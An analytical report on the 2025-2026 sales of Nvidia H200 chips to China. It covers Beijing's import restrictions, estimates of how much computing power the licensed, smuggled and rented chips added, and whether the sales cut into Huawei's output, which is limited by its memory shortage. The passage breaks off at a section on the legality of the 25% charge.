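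In August, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, had to approve each purchase. The United States would let each approved company buy up to 100,000 H200s, but Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland.

Regulators told the companies that they could use the chips in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. The offer was of limited use because Hong Kong is short of data-centre space and electricity (Business Standard, 2026). An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so a company that brought 10,000 chips to the mainland and installed another 90,000 in Hong Kong would need up to 63 megawatts there for the chips alone, before cooling and the rest of the servers.

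In early November Beijing still had not approved large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Neither the planning commission nor the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology answered Reuters' requests for comment.

### Customers for Chinese chips

Most accounts of Beijing's motives start with its own chip industry. Technopolis News reports that Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. The restrictions support this view because they push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. They require a certain ratio of Chinese chips, favour those chips for inference and make buyers justify each foreign purchase.

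The case for restricting purchases of Nvidia's chips is stronger than the case for simple protectionism. A new chip improves when demanding customers use it, because they find faults and write the software it lacks. But the first customers do most of this work. If ByteDance's engineers spend months getting a large model to train reliably on Huawei's chips, Huawei can fix the problems they find, and Alibaba then gets a better product without having done that work. Each company would therefore prefer to buy from Nvidia while another helps improve Huawei's chips. A government that wants a domestic chip industry has a reason to make them all use domestic chips.

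Beijing is also spending heavily on domestic chipmaking, with support that Wang and Delach put at as much as $70 billion. That money would do much less good if China's largest chip buyers returned to Nvidia as soon as Washington allowed it.

Beijing also worries about CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. In July 2025 *People's Daily* published an interview warning that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in customers and arguing that China needed its own programming tools. Huang and American officials had publicly cited this lock-in as a reason to sell China the chips.

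However, if Chinese factories already sell every chip they can make, keeping out H200s gives them no extra sales this year and leaves Chinese data centres with less computing power. Supporters of the policy can reply that chipmakers plan years ahead. Before paying for a new production line, a company needs to know that it will still have customers when the line opens, and cheap imports of better chips would make that much less certain.

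### Fear of another cut-off

Chinese companies had recently seen with the H20 how quickly American chip supplies could stop. In December 2025, after Trump approved H200 sales to China, a commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily* argued that a temporary loosening of export controls could not repair the loss of trust, and that companies would still have to worry about future interruptions.

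If H200 supplies were cut off, a company could keep using the chips it had already installed, but it could not add more or easily replace those that failed. This is a greater risk for inference than for training, because a model that has been trained keeps working even if no more H200s arrive, while inference continues for as long as people use the model and needs more chips as their number grows. By reserving imported chips for training, Beijing could get much of their benefit without making popular services depend on them.

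Chinese processors are further behind in training large models than in running them, so the policy also uses foreign chips where they are hardest to replace.

Nvidia halted H200 sales to China in November 2026, only ten months after Washington allowed them. Whatever the reason, the halt gave new support to the fear that China's supply could be cut off.

### Security worries

Beijing's security complaint is unusual because an agency made it publicly. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and demanded an explanation under three laws on cybersecurity and data. State media warned that foreign chips might allow surveillance, tracking or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied wrongdoing.

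The accusation concerned the H20, but the terms of the H200 sales gave Chinese officials further grounds for suspicion. An American laboratory handled chips from every shipment, Nvidia had to tell the US government about some of the buyers' customers, and members of Congress wanted to track exported chips. None of this proves that an H200 contains a backdoor, but an American official would probably object to a Chinese chip sold under the same conditions.

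Security concerns explain the reported ban on H200s in the armed forces, government agencies and critical infrastructure better than they explain the limit on how many each company could bring in. ByteDance and Tencent hold personal data on hundreds of millions of people, so if Beijing believed that H200s were being used to spy on their owners, it would have been strange to let each of them have 10,000. Sending the rest to Hong Kong would also have done little for security, because the same companies would be using them there.

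### Bargaining with Washington

The sources who told Reuters about the January block did not know whether Beijing meant it as a bargaining tactic, but it plausibly did. Washington can demand less for a chip that China seems able to do without, and refusing the H200 might have persuaded the Americans to offer something better, such as Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment. Chinese state media encouraged the impression that China could wait. In March, a *Global Times* headline quoted an analyst who thought Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional".

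The timing only weakly supports this explanation. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) took the January approvals as a sign of warmer relations before Trump's visit, then planned for April. But when Trump met Xi in May, Beijing gave him no H200 purchases to announce. It eased the restrictions two months later, and the reports of that decision mention no American concession in return. They attribute it to a domestic shortage of computing power caused by soaring demand.

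### What the technology companies wanted

By December 2025, before the sales were legal, China's technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or roughly $54 billion in total. Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. Buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need, so the true demand may have been lower. Even so, the total that Beijing considered in July was less than a tenth of those orders. It was also less than half of what companies had requested from the government, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026).

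Prices on the unofficial market are harder to inflate than orders. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (close to $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, AsiaOne's source said. That was about triple the price a year earlier. Beijing's restrictions were probably not the only cause, since American action against smugglers also reduced supply. But companies would not pay such prices for a chip they could easily replace with a Chinese one.

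ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with US export rules. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card. They suggest that many developers would accept a weaker Nvidia chip to get more computing power and keep using CUDA.

The companies' interests partly align with Beijing's. Alibaba launched its own AI processor, the Zhenwu 810E, in early 2026. Its model developers would benefit from H200s, but its chip designers benefit when rivals cannot buy them. State-run newspapers were also divided. Wang and Delach found that *People's Daily* and *Securities Times* acknowledged that China lacked the best chips for training large models, even as other official commentary warned against depending on Nvidia.

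The limited imports were a compromise between these positions. Analysts told Feng that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, thought domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

Beijing could be strict partly because Chinese companies could rent faster Nvidia chips abroad. The American rule on remote access blocked much of that access in November 2026. Beijing's restrictions had been an inconvenience for ByteDance and Alibaba, but they could now do much more harm, and the companies have a stronger case to put to the planning commission for easing them.

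## How much computing power the sales gave China

The sales added little to China's computing power. Nvidia probably sold China fewer than 100,000 H200s in its best quarter, equal to about 3% of the computing power Chinese companies already had access to. Four figures published within two weeks in November 2026 measure different stages between permission and delivery: the US government had approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for China, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, several Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each, and Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in one quarter. A chip adds to China's computing power only when a Chinese company can run it.

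### Chips approved, stored and delivered

In July, Kessler said the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. The public learned the totals on 19 November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records under a 2018 export control law. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the totals as 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved.

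Applicants had asked to export 3,444,160 chips, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about one in four, according to a BIS summary dated 11 May cited in J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). On 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the policy, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone.

Cameron's figure for approved H200s alone was nearly 580,000, so if it covers the same months, the other 300,000 or so were AMD's MI325X.

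AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists some of the buyers. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has all four on its list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for

272,000 ÷ 879,868 ≈ 31% of the approved chips.

Chris McGuire called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The figures are for approvals, though he spoke of chips "sent to China". When BIS drew up its summary in May, Nvidia had not delivered any H200s under the new policy, Reuters reported at the time.

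The Hong Kong estimate of 600,000 H200s, which two unnamed people gave to Reuters, is the hardest to reconcile with the other figures. Every H200 there should have had a US licence, but BIS seems to have approved fewer than 600,000 in total by May. BIS may have approved more over the summer, or the estimate may be too high, as Nvidia's sales figures also suggest.

The figure for deliveries to the mainland comes from one person, who told Reuters that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. That would be 30,000 chips if "several" means three, or 60,000 if it means six. Three people also told Reuters that small quantities had arrived through intermediaries, according to AsiaOne, but they did not say how many.

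### How many chips $2.4 billion buys

Nvidia's revenue is the firmest of the four figures, though Nvidia did not say how many chips it covers. At $27,000 each, the price in Chinese companies' orders of December 2025, the number is

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips.

The actual price may have been higher than $27,000. If Nvidia had raised that price by a third to pass on the whole tariff, buyers would have paid $36,000 and the same revenue would represent about 67,000 chips. Prices inside China were higher still. A Chinese university agreed in October to buy two H200s for 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026). Dividing the revenue by that price gives only 37,000 chips, which is almost certainly too low because the university's price includes a dealer's markup that Nvidia never receives.

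The $2.4 billion may also include some slower H20s, or complete servers, in which case part of the money paid for other components. The 89,000 is therefore a high estimate, and the comparisons below use it to avoid understating what China received.

Sales in the previous quarter were below $890 million. At $27,000 per chip, that adds at most 33,000 chips, so Nvidia sold China no more than about 122,000 H200s from January until late October. The large internet companies received 30,000 to 60,000 of them. Some of the rest may have gone to other buyers, and some may be among the chips in Hong Kong.

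### Comparison with a data centre and with China's total

Researchers compare AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so 89,000 H200s are 89,000 H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for the H200's better memory, so the comparison is fairer for training than for inference.

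By this measure, the quarter's sales could have filled one of China's largest data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its data centre directory, that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei equipped the site with its own Ascend chips, and the whole site cost an estimated $6.4 billion.

American sites are much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the same group put Horinger at about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. That implies

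81,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.16 million H100-equivalents

for Colossus 2. All the H200s that Nvidia sold China in its best quarter would come to about 8% of that one site.

China's total is much less certain, because no government or company publishes it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese production and capacity rented from cloud companies. The result is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. ChinaTalk compares this with a world total of 20 million and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. The quarter's sales come to

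89,000 ÷ 2.8 million ≈ 3.2%

of China's total, or between 2% and 5% across ChinaTalk's range.

The 20 million figure is Epoch AI's estimate of all AI computing power sold up to the end of 2025. China and the rest of the world have both added chips since then, so the licensed sales are probably an even smaller share of what China has now.

### If all the approved chips had arrived

The result changes a great deal if China had received all 880,000 chips. The MI325X scores about 20,900 on total processing performance against the H200's 15,800, so each one is worth about 1.32 H100-equivalents. Taking Cameron's 580,000 H200s and treating the rest as AMD chips,

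580,000 + (300,000 × 1.32) ≈ 980,000 H100-equivalents.

That is about 35% of ChinaTalk's estimate for China, and 84% of Colossus 2. The American AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The approved chips would have added about a quarter of that amount to the computing power Chinese companies already used.

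Forecasts made before the sales assumed or allowed for even more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese companies could then build some of the largest data centres in the world and compete with American companies to build them in other countries.

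The forecast of three million chips was about 34 times the sales in the best quarter. It was still a reasonable concern, because by May companies had applied to sell China 3.4 million chips. BIS rejected or had not approved three quarters of those, and Beijing then blocked most of the chips BIS approved. The forecast depended on both governments letting the chips through, so the low sales do not show that its reasoning was wrong.

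Bloomberg Intelligence's lower forecast of $10 billion a year, which assumed that Beijing would cooperate, equals about 370,000 chips a year at $27,000 each. Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October were close to that pace, at an annual rate of $9.6 billion, but lasted only one quarter.

The table puts the quantities on one scale. The first row assumes that five companies received 10,000 chips each.

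| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Compared with China's 2.8 million | Compared with Colossus 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivered to five internet companies | 50,000 | 2% | 4% |
| Sold in the quarter to October | 89,000 | 3% | 8% |
| Forecast by Bloomberg Intelligence for a year | 370,000 | 13% | 32% |
| In storage in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 21% | 52% |
| Approved from December to May | 980,000 | 35% | 84% |
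| Council on Foreign Relations' assumption for 2026 | 3,000,000 | 107% | 259% |

These figures also roughly show how far the sales could have narrowed the American lead. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That is about 14 million H100-equivalents, or about 5.1 times ChinaTalk's total for China. Adding 89,000 H200s to China's total lowers that ratio only to 4.9. The approved chips would have lowered it to 3.8, and three million H200s to 2.4.

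The calculation is crude. It assumes that American computing power stays fixed, although US companies buy chips faster than anyone else. It also counts some capacity twice, because Chinese companies rent part of their computing power from the same five companies. Comparing China with Google alone avoids some of these problems. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. China as a whole would still have had less than Google if it had received every approved chip, but more if it had received three million H200s.

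### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed investigation

Smugglers have probably brought far more computing power into China than Nvidia sold under the 25% arrangement. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Nvidia sold at most 122,000 H200s from January to October, assuming a price of $27,000 each. The median smuggling estimate is more than five times that number, and the low estimate is more than twice that number.

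Epoch AI's median would be about a third of China's total computing power, which implies a total of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. That is below ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million but within its range. The quarter's licensed sales would be 4% to 5% of the 2 million total, a higher but still small share.

Estimates of smuggling vary so widely because the evidence, such as trade statistics, is indirect. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Undeclared AI servers could account for the $3.2 billion gap, but countries often record the same trade differently, for instance when goods pass through a third port. The gap is also too small to explain the whole estimate. Even if all of it went on chips at $30,000 each, it would buy only about 107,000.

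Prices are further evidence that banned chips are reaching China. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a server with Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, AsiaOne reports. These asking prices suggest that sellers could get the servers, but do not show how many were sold.

The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company where Alice Huang was an executive. US officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. It also openly rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Its chips would count as rented capacity if they stayed in those data centres and as smuggled if they went on to China.

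Three governments have looked into Megaspeed, according to Tang. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In June 2025 its agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took charge of the criminal investigation. Singapore confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated "potential false declarations" about servers that passed through its territory to Malaysia and might then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia said the same week that it was checking whether anyone had re-exported chips from its territory and whether its law allowed this.

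None of this establishes that Megaspeed broke the law, and the official statements Tang quotes give no number of chips, so the case can't confirm or correct Epoch AI's estimate. American investigators have been working on this one company for about two years, which shows how hard the chips are to count.

Licensed sales and smuggling may also overlap. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said that some of Nvidia's licence applications relied on intermediaries that could be fronts for smugglers. The committee based this on public reports about the firms, and it described diversion as a risk, not as something it knew had happened.

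### Capacity that Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies may get more computing power from foreign data centres than from smugglers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the rented amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Nobody outside the industry knows the actual figure, because cloud companies do not publish it and, as far as the author knows, do not report it to the US government.

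The upper limit of nine million H100-equivalents is only what is arithmetically possible. Cloud companies headquartered in the United States have about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. Some of that capacity serves American AI developers, and the post examines how much of the rest Chinese customers could be using. Nine million would be more than half of those companies' total and over three times ChinaTalk's estimate for China from all sources, so the real figure is very unlikely to be close to it.

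Even at the lower limit of 670,000 H100-equivalents, renting would give Chinese companies more than five times as much computing power as the licensed H200s could have given them by late October. ChinaTalk also ranks rented capacity and domestic chips as the two largest parts of China's supply.

Rented capacity is less secure than chips in China, because an American rule or the foreign owner can cut off access. If the November rule on remote access removes much of that capacity, Chinese companies will have less computing power overall, and each H200 they own will make up a larger share of the total.

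### What chip counts reveal about Chinese models

A count of chips can show roughly how large a model a company could train, and how quickly. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of processing on H800 chips, which do arithmetic at the same speed as the H200. A company with 10,000 H200s has 240,000 chip-hours a day, so it could repeat that run in

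2.8 million ÷ 240,000 ≈ 12 days.

A delivery of that size is therefore useful to a company such as ByteDance or Tencent. But V3 is two years old, and DeepSeek's figure left out the experiments before the final run. The leading American developers now work with far more. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had divided 4 million H100-equivalents equally at the end of 2025, each would have had 1.3 million, or 130 times what a Chinese company received in H200s.

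China's total computing power is a poor guide to how capable its best model can be, because no single developer controls all the chips. Nine companies with 10,000 H200s each have as many chips in total as one company with 90,000, but none of the nine can train as large a model in the same time.

The chips may also sit idle much of the time. ChinaTalk made a second estimate of China's computing power by calculating how many chips would be needed for the work they do. The result depends mainly on the share of China's chips that are working at any moment, for which ChinaTalk uses a central estimate of 20% and a plausible range of 10% to 30%. Each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the H200s Nvidia sold under the arrangement. A Chinese company could gain as much computing power by keeping its existing chips busier as it would from a large delivery.

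The first substantial deliveries came in August, so licensed H200s contributed almost nothing to Chinese models that finished training before then. Newly sold chips also take time to install. Epoch AI assumes about three months between sale and use, which would mean that many of the chips sold in the quarter to October would not be running until around the end of 2026.

A strong Chinese model does not prove that its developer had American chips. Meituan, a food delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's account is accurate, Chinese developers can train very large models without the H200, though the number of weights alone does not show how good the model is or how much longer training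 took.

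## Whether US sales hold back China's own chipmakers

Huawei and its Chinese rivals could not make enough AI chips in 2026 to meet demand, so Nvidia's sales probably took very few orders from them. This weakens the argument, made by Krishnan and other White House officials, that selling older American chips to China deprives Huawei of revenue. The argument still has some force, because competition from Nvidia could push down Huawei's prices or draw away its most demanding users even while Huawei sells every chip it makes.

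### When an Nvidia sale costs Huawei a sale

The two American camps disagree about whether Chinese chipmakers are limited by a shortage of customers or by a shortage of factory capacity and memory. If customers are short, large American sales should leave Huawei with unsold stock and less reason to expand. If capacity and memory are short, Chinese chipmakers will sell everything they make whether or not Nvidia sells in China.

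Either camp could be right, depending on how many chips Nvidia sells. Chinese makers start to lose sales only when Nvidia has filled the gap between what Chinese companies want and what Chinese factories can make:

lost Chinese sales = Nvidia's sales − (total demand − Chinese capacity),

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million chips and Chinese factories can make 1.5 million of similar quality. Nvidia could sell 1.5 million without costing Huawei a single order. If it sold 2 million, Chinese makers would lose 500,000 sales.

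### Huawei's output and its memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia that year. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's estimated 2026 output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, a gap that *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) rounds to 25 times.

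The estimate for 2025 is four times the maximum Kessler gave Congress that June. If it is right, Huawei made more chips in 2025 than the 580,000 H200s BIS later approved, although each H200 is faster.

Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it from foreign makers before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production this year shows how much depends on finding memory:

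| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, more common memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The 240,000 figure may be optimistic. No Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume as of late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells chips with what it calls its own high-bandwidth memory but has not named the supplier.

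Extra orders cannot quickly fix the memory shortage. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, barely more than it makes now. Higher prices might attract more smuggled memory or persuade Chinese memory makers to switch production lines sooner, so demand can affect supply somewhat, but only slowly.

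Chinese chipmakers bought much of the stockpiled memory while Nvidia was still selling the H20 in China without needing a licence. This is also evidence against the idea that American competition discourages them.

However, opponents of the sales sometimes overstate Huawei's weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. But a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times Nvidia's output this year.

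### The Horinger data centre

Some of these chips go to Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to count the cooling units on each building. They estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much electricity the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Moving fans and water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that buildings there were running, though one of the four had not yet started up.

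Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. Their estimate was roughly 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. The range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because satellite images don't show which chips are inside.

On these estimates, about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026 are at this one site. Huawei owns the chips there, but the site probably serves many outside users, and Huawei was raising the 910C's price in the same year, which it would have had little reason to do if it had a surplus. This makes it less likely that Huawei was using the site for chips it could not sell.

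Horinger is also growing slowly by American standards. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

### The Ascend 950 and the H200

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The table compares them with the older 910C and the H200. The Huawei prices are the minimum quotes reported in September 2026, and the H200 price comes from Chinese companies' orders in December 2025.

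| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 | 3.2 | $16,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 | $12,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | up to 144 | 4.0 | $37,000 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 | $27,000 |

The 950 does arithmetic about half as fast as the H200 and is slower than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the processor smaller so that fewer would have defects. TSMC in Taiwan made many of the 910C's processors, whereas the 950 relies much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

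The 950 compares better with the H200 when a model uses 4-bit numbers, as some now do to save memory. Its speed then doubles to about 2,000 trillion operations per second. The H200, like other Hopper chips, has no 4-bit mode, so it stays at its 8-bit speed, which nearly matches the 950's 4-bit speed. The 950DT also has more than 80% of the H200's memory bandwidth.

### Prices and order books

On 17 September 2026 Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters that the company could not produce enough to meet demand even within China. He expected the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand in about 2029, and China's perhaps later, according to the transcript in 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). Xu has an obvious interest in making Huawei's product sound popular. Huawei's decision to postpone a wider launch abroad and serve Chinese customers first, reported in Shilov's *Huawei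 shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026), is stronger evidence of a shortage because it meant giving up foreign sales.

Chip prices support his view. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported sharp increases at Huawei and its rival Cambricon. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), the price of Huawei's 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, and the price of Cambricon's next chip had risen by 20% to 30%.

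Those increases came just as Nvidia's licensed sales were picking up. Nvidia sold China up to 89,000 H200s between late July and late October, equal to about 40% of what Huawei makes in an average quarter:

89,000 ÷ (880,000 ÷ 4) ≈ 40%.

If Chinese makers had been short of customers, competition on that scale should have held their prices down. Rising memory costs explain much of the price increase, so it is an imperfect measure of demand. But a company with unsold chips would have found it hard to pass those costs on.

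Orders were growing too. In June the smaller Chinese chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX expected to deliver at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance this year. By September the figure had risen to 100,000, and Iluvatar was handing over processors it had meant to keep for itself, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. Huawei was ByteDance's largest supplier of AI chips, and ByteDance had received only about 10,000 H200s.

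Huawei expected AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AI Directory's *Huawei AI chip orders rise*. Morgan Stanley estimated the total for all Chinese suppliers at about $21 billion and expected them to meet 86% of Chinese demand by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

Market share is weaker evidence than prices or orders because a company's share can grow when a competitor leaves, even if it makes no more chips. If two companies each sell a million chips and one leaves, the other's share doubles from 50% to 100%. Xu said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, but admitted that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect. Mujtaba's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports a forecast that Huawei's share will reach 60% this year.

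The prices in the table do suggest a better version of the argument for selling. The 950DT costs over a third more than the H200 did and does half the arithmetic. If Chinese companies could freely buy H200s at $27,000, Huawei would probably have to charge much less for the 950DT. It might sell just as many but have less money to spend on its next design. If the price fell to the $20,000 or so that Epoch AI had assumed, Huawei would lose about $17,000 a card. Huawei would face less pressure to cut the prices of the 910C and the 950PR, because at the quoted prices both already offer slightly more arithmetic per dollar than the H200.

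### Running models and training them

Chinese chips have become good enough to run popular models. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for customers on Huawei's 950DT chip. DeepSeek said the chips were already handling large amounts of live traffic.

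According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), the average request contained about 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model typically began to answer within 277 milliseconds and then wrote about 138 tokens per second.

The quick start owes a lot to DeepSeek's software. About 97.2% of each request repeated text that the system had already processed and stored, such as the earlier part of a conversation. The chips had to work through only

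98,440 × 2.8% ≈ 2,760 new tokens.

The writing speed is better evidence of the chip's own performance, because it depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the 950DT's bandwidth is close to the H200's.

DeepSeek also calculated that each card brought in about 118 yuan an hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a card would earn back a purchase price of 250,000 yuan in

250,000 ÷ 118 ≈ 2,120 hours,

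or about 88 days. This leaves out electricity, the rest of the server and any time the card sits idle, but it helps explain why customers accepted Huawei's price increases.

Training on Huawei's chips has gone much worse. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next model to Huawei's chips. Chip failures disrupt training more than running a model because thousands of chips have to exchange results after every batch of data, so one faulty chip can hold up all the others. When a chip that is only running a model fails, the operator can send its users to another server.

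Huawei thinks it is catching up. Liao Heng, chief scientist at its chip design arm HiSilicon, told reporters that leading laboratories now write more of their own low-level code in newer programming languages and depend less on CUDA than they did two years ago. Xu said that training tests on the 950DT had gone well and that large deliveries would begin around the end of 2026. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

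Huawei had few new training chips to sell for most of 2026, so the H200s that Chinese companies used for training replaced almost nothing it could have supplied. That could change in 2027, when the 950DT should be available in larger numbers, but demand may still exceed supply. Liao expected six or seven leading Chinese laboratories to train very large models over the next two years, using clusters of about 200,000 chips. Six such clusters would need 1.2 million chips, almost four times the number of 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

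US chip sales could still slow Huawei by changing who uses its Ascend chips. Epoch AI describes a possible "flywheel" in which AI labs that train on Ascend help Huawei improve the chips, and the better chips help the labs build better models. If ByteDance trained on H200s instead, Huawei could sell the same Ascend chips to a less expert customer, such as a provincial data centre. Huawei's revenue would not fall, but it would learn less about how to improve its chips. This is the best argument for the US sales while Huawei can sell every chip it makes. The argument was probably weak in 2026, because 10,000 H200s were far too few for ByteDance to stop working with Chinese chips.

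### What free sales might have done

The H200 episode is a weak test of whether US sales hold back China's chipmakers because Beijing limited the imports. Nvidia had only one quarter of substantial sales, and Chinese officials pressed buyers to keep using domestic chips. That pressure would have protected Huawei's orders even if its customers had preferred to switch to Nvidia. It is still unknown what Chinese companies would do if they could buy as many H200s as they wanted for several years.

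In December 2025, Chinese companies had orders in for more than two million H200s that they could not get. If even half of those orders reflected real demand beyond what Chinese factories could supply, Chinese companies could have bought all of the roughly 980,000 H100-equivalents that BIS approved by May without Huawei losing many sales. Huawei might well have lost some sales if they had bought the three million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' forecast. This estimate is rough, because the orders may have been inflated and some of these buyers might have cancelled orders for Huawei's Ascend chips if their H200s had arrived.

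The answer may also change as Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI uses forecasts in which CXMT, China's largest memory maker, raises its monthly production of wafers for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. If Chinese chipmakers eventually have chips to spare, American exports could take customers from them. But the United States would have to sell China something considerably better than the H200 to compete, because Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in late 2028 and Epoch AI expects it to come close to the B200.

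## Whether the government could lawfully take 25%

The 25% charge on H200 sales may have been illegal. It was a tariff, but it worked very much like a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids. No court had ruled on it by early December 2026, and the companies in the best position to sue have little reason to.

### What the law forbids

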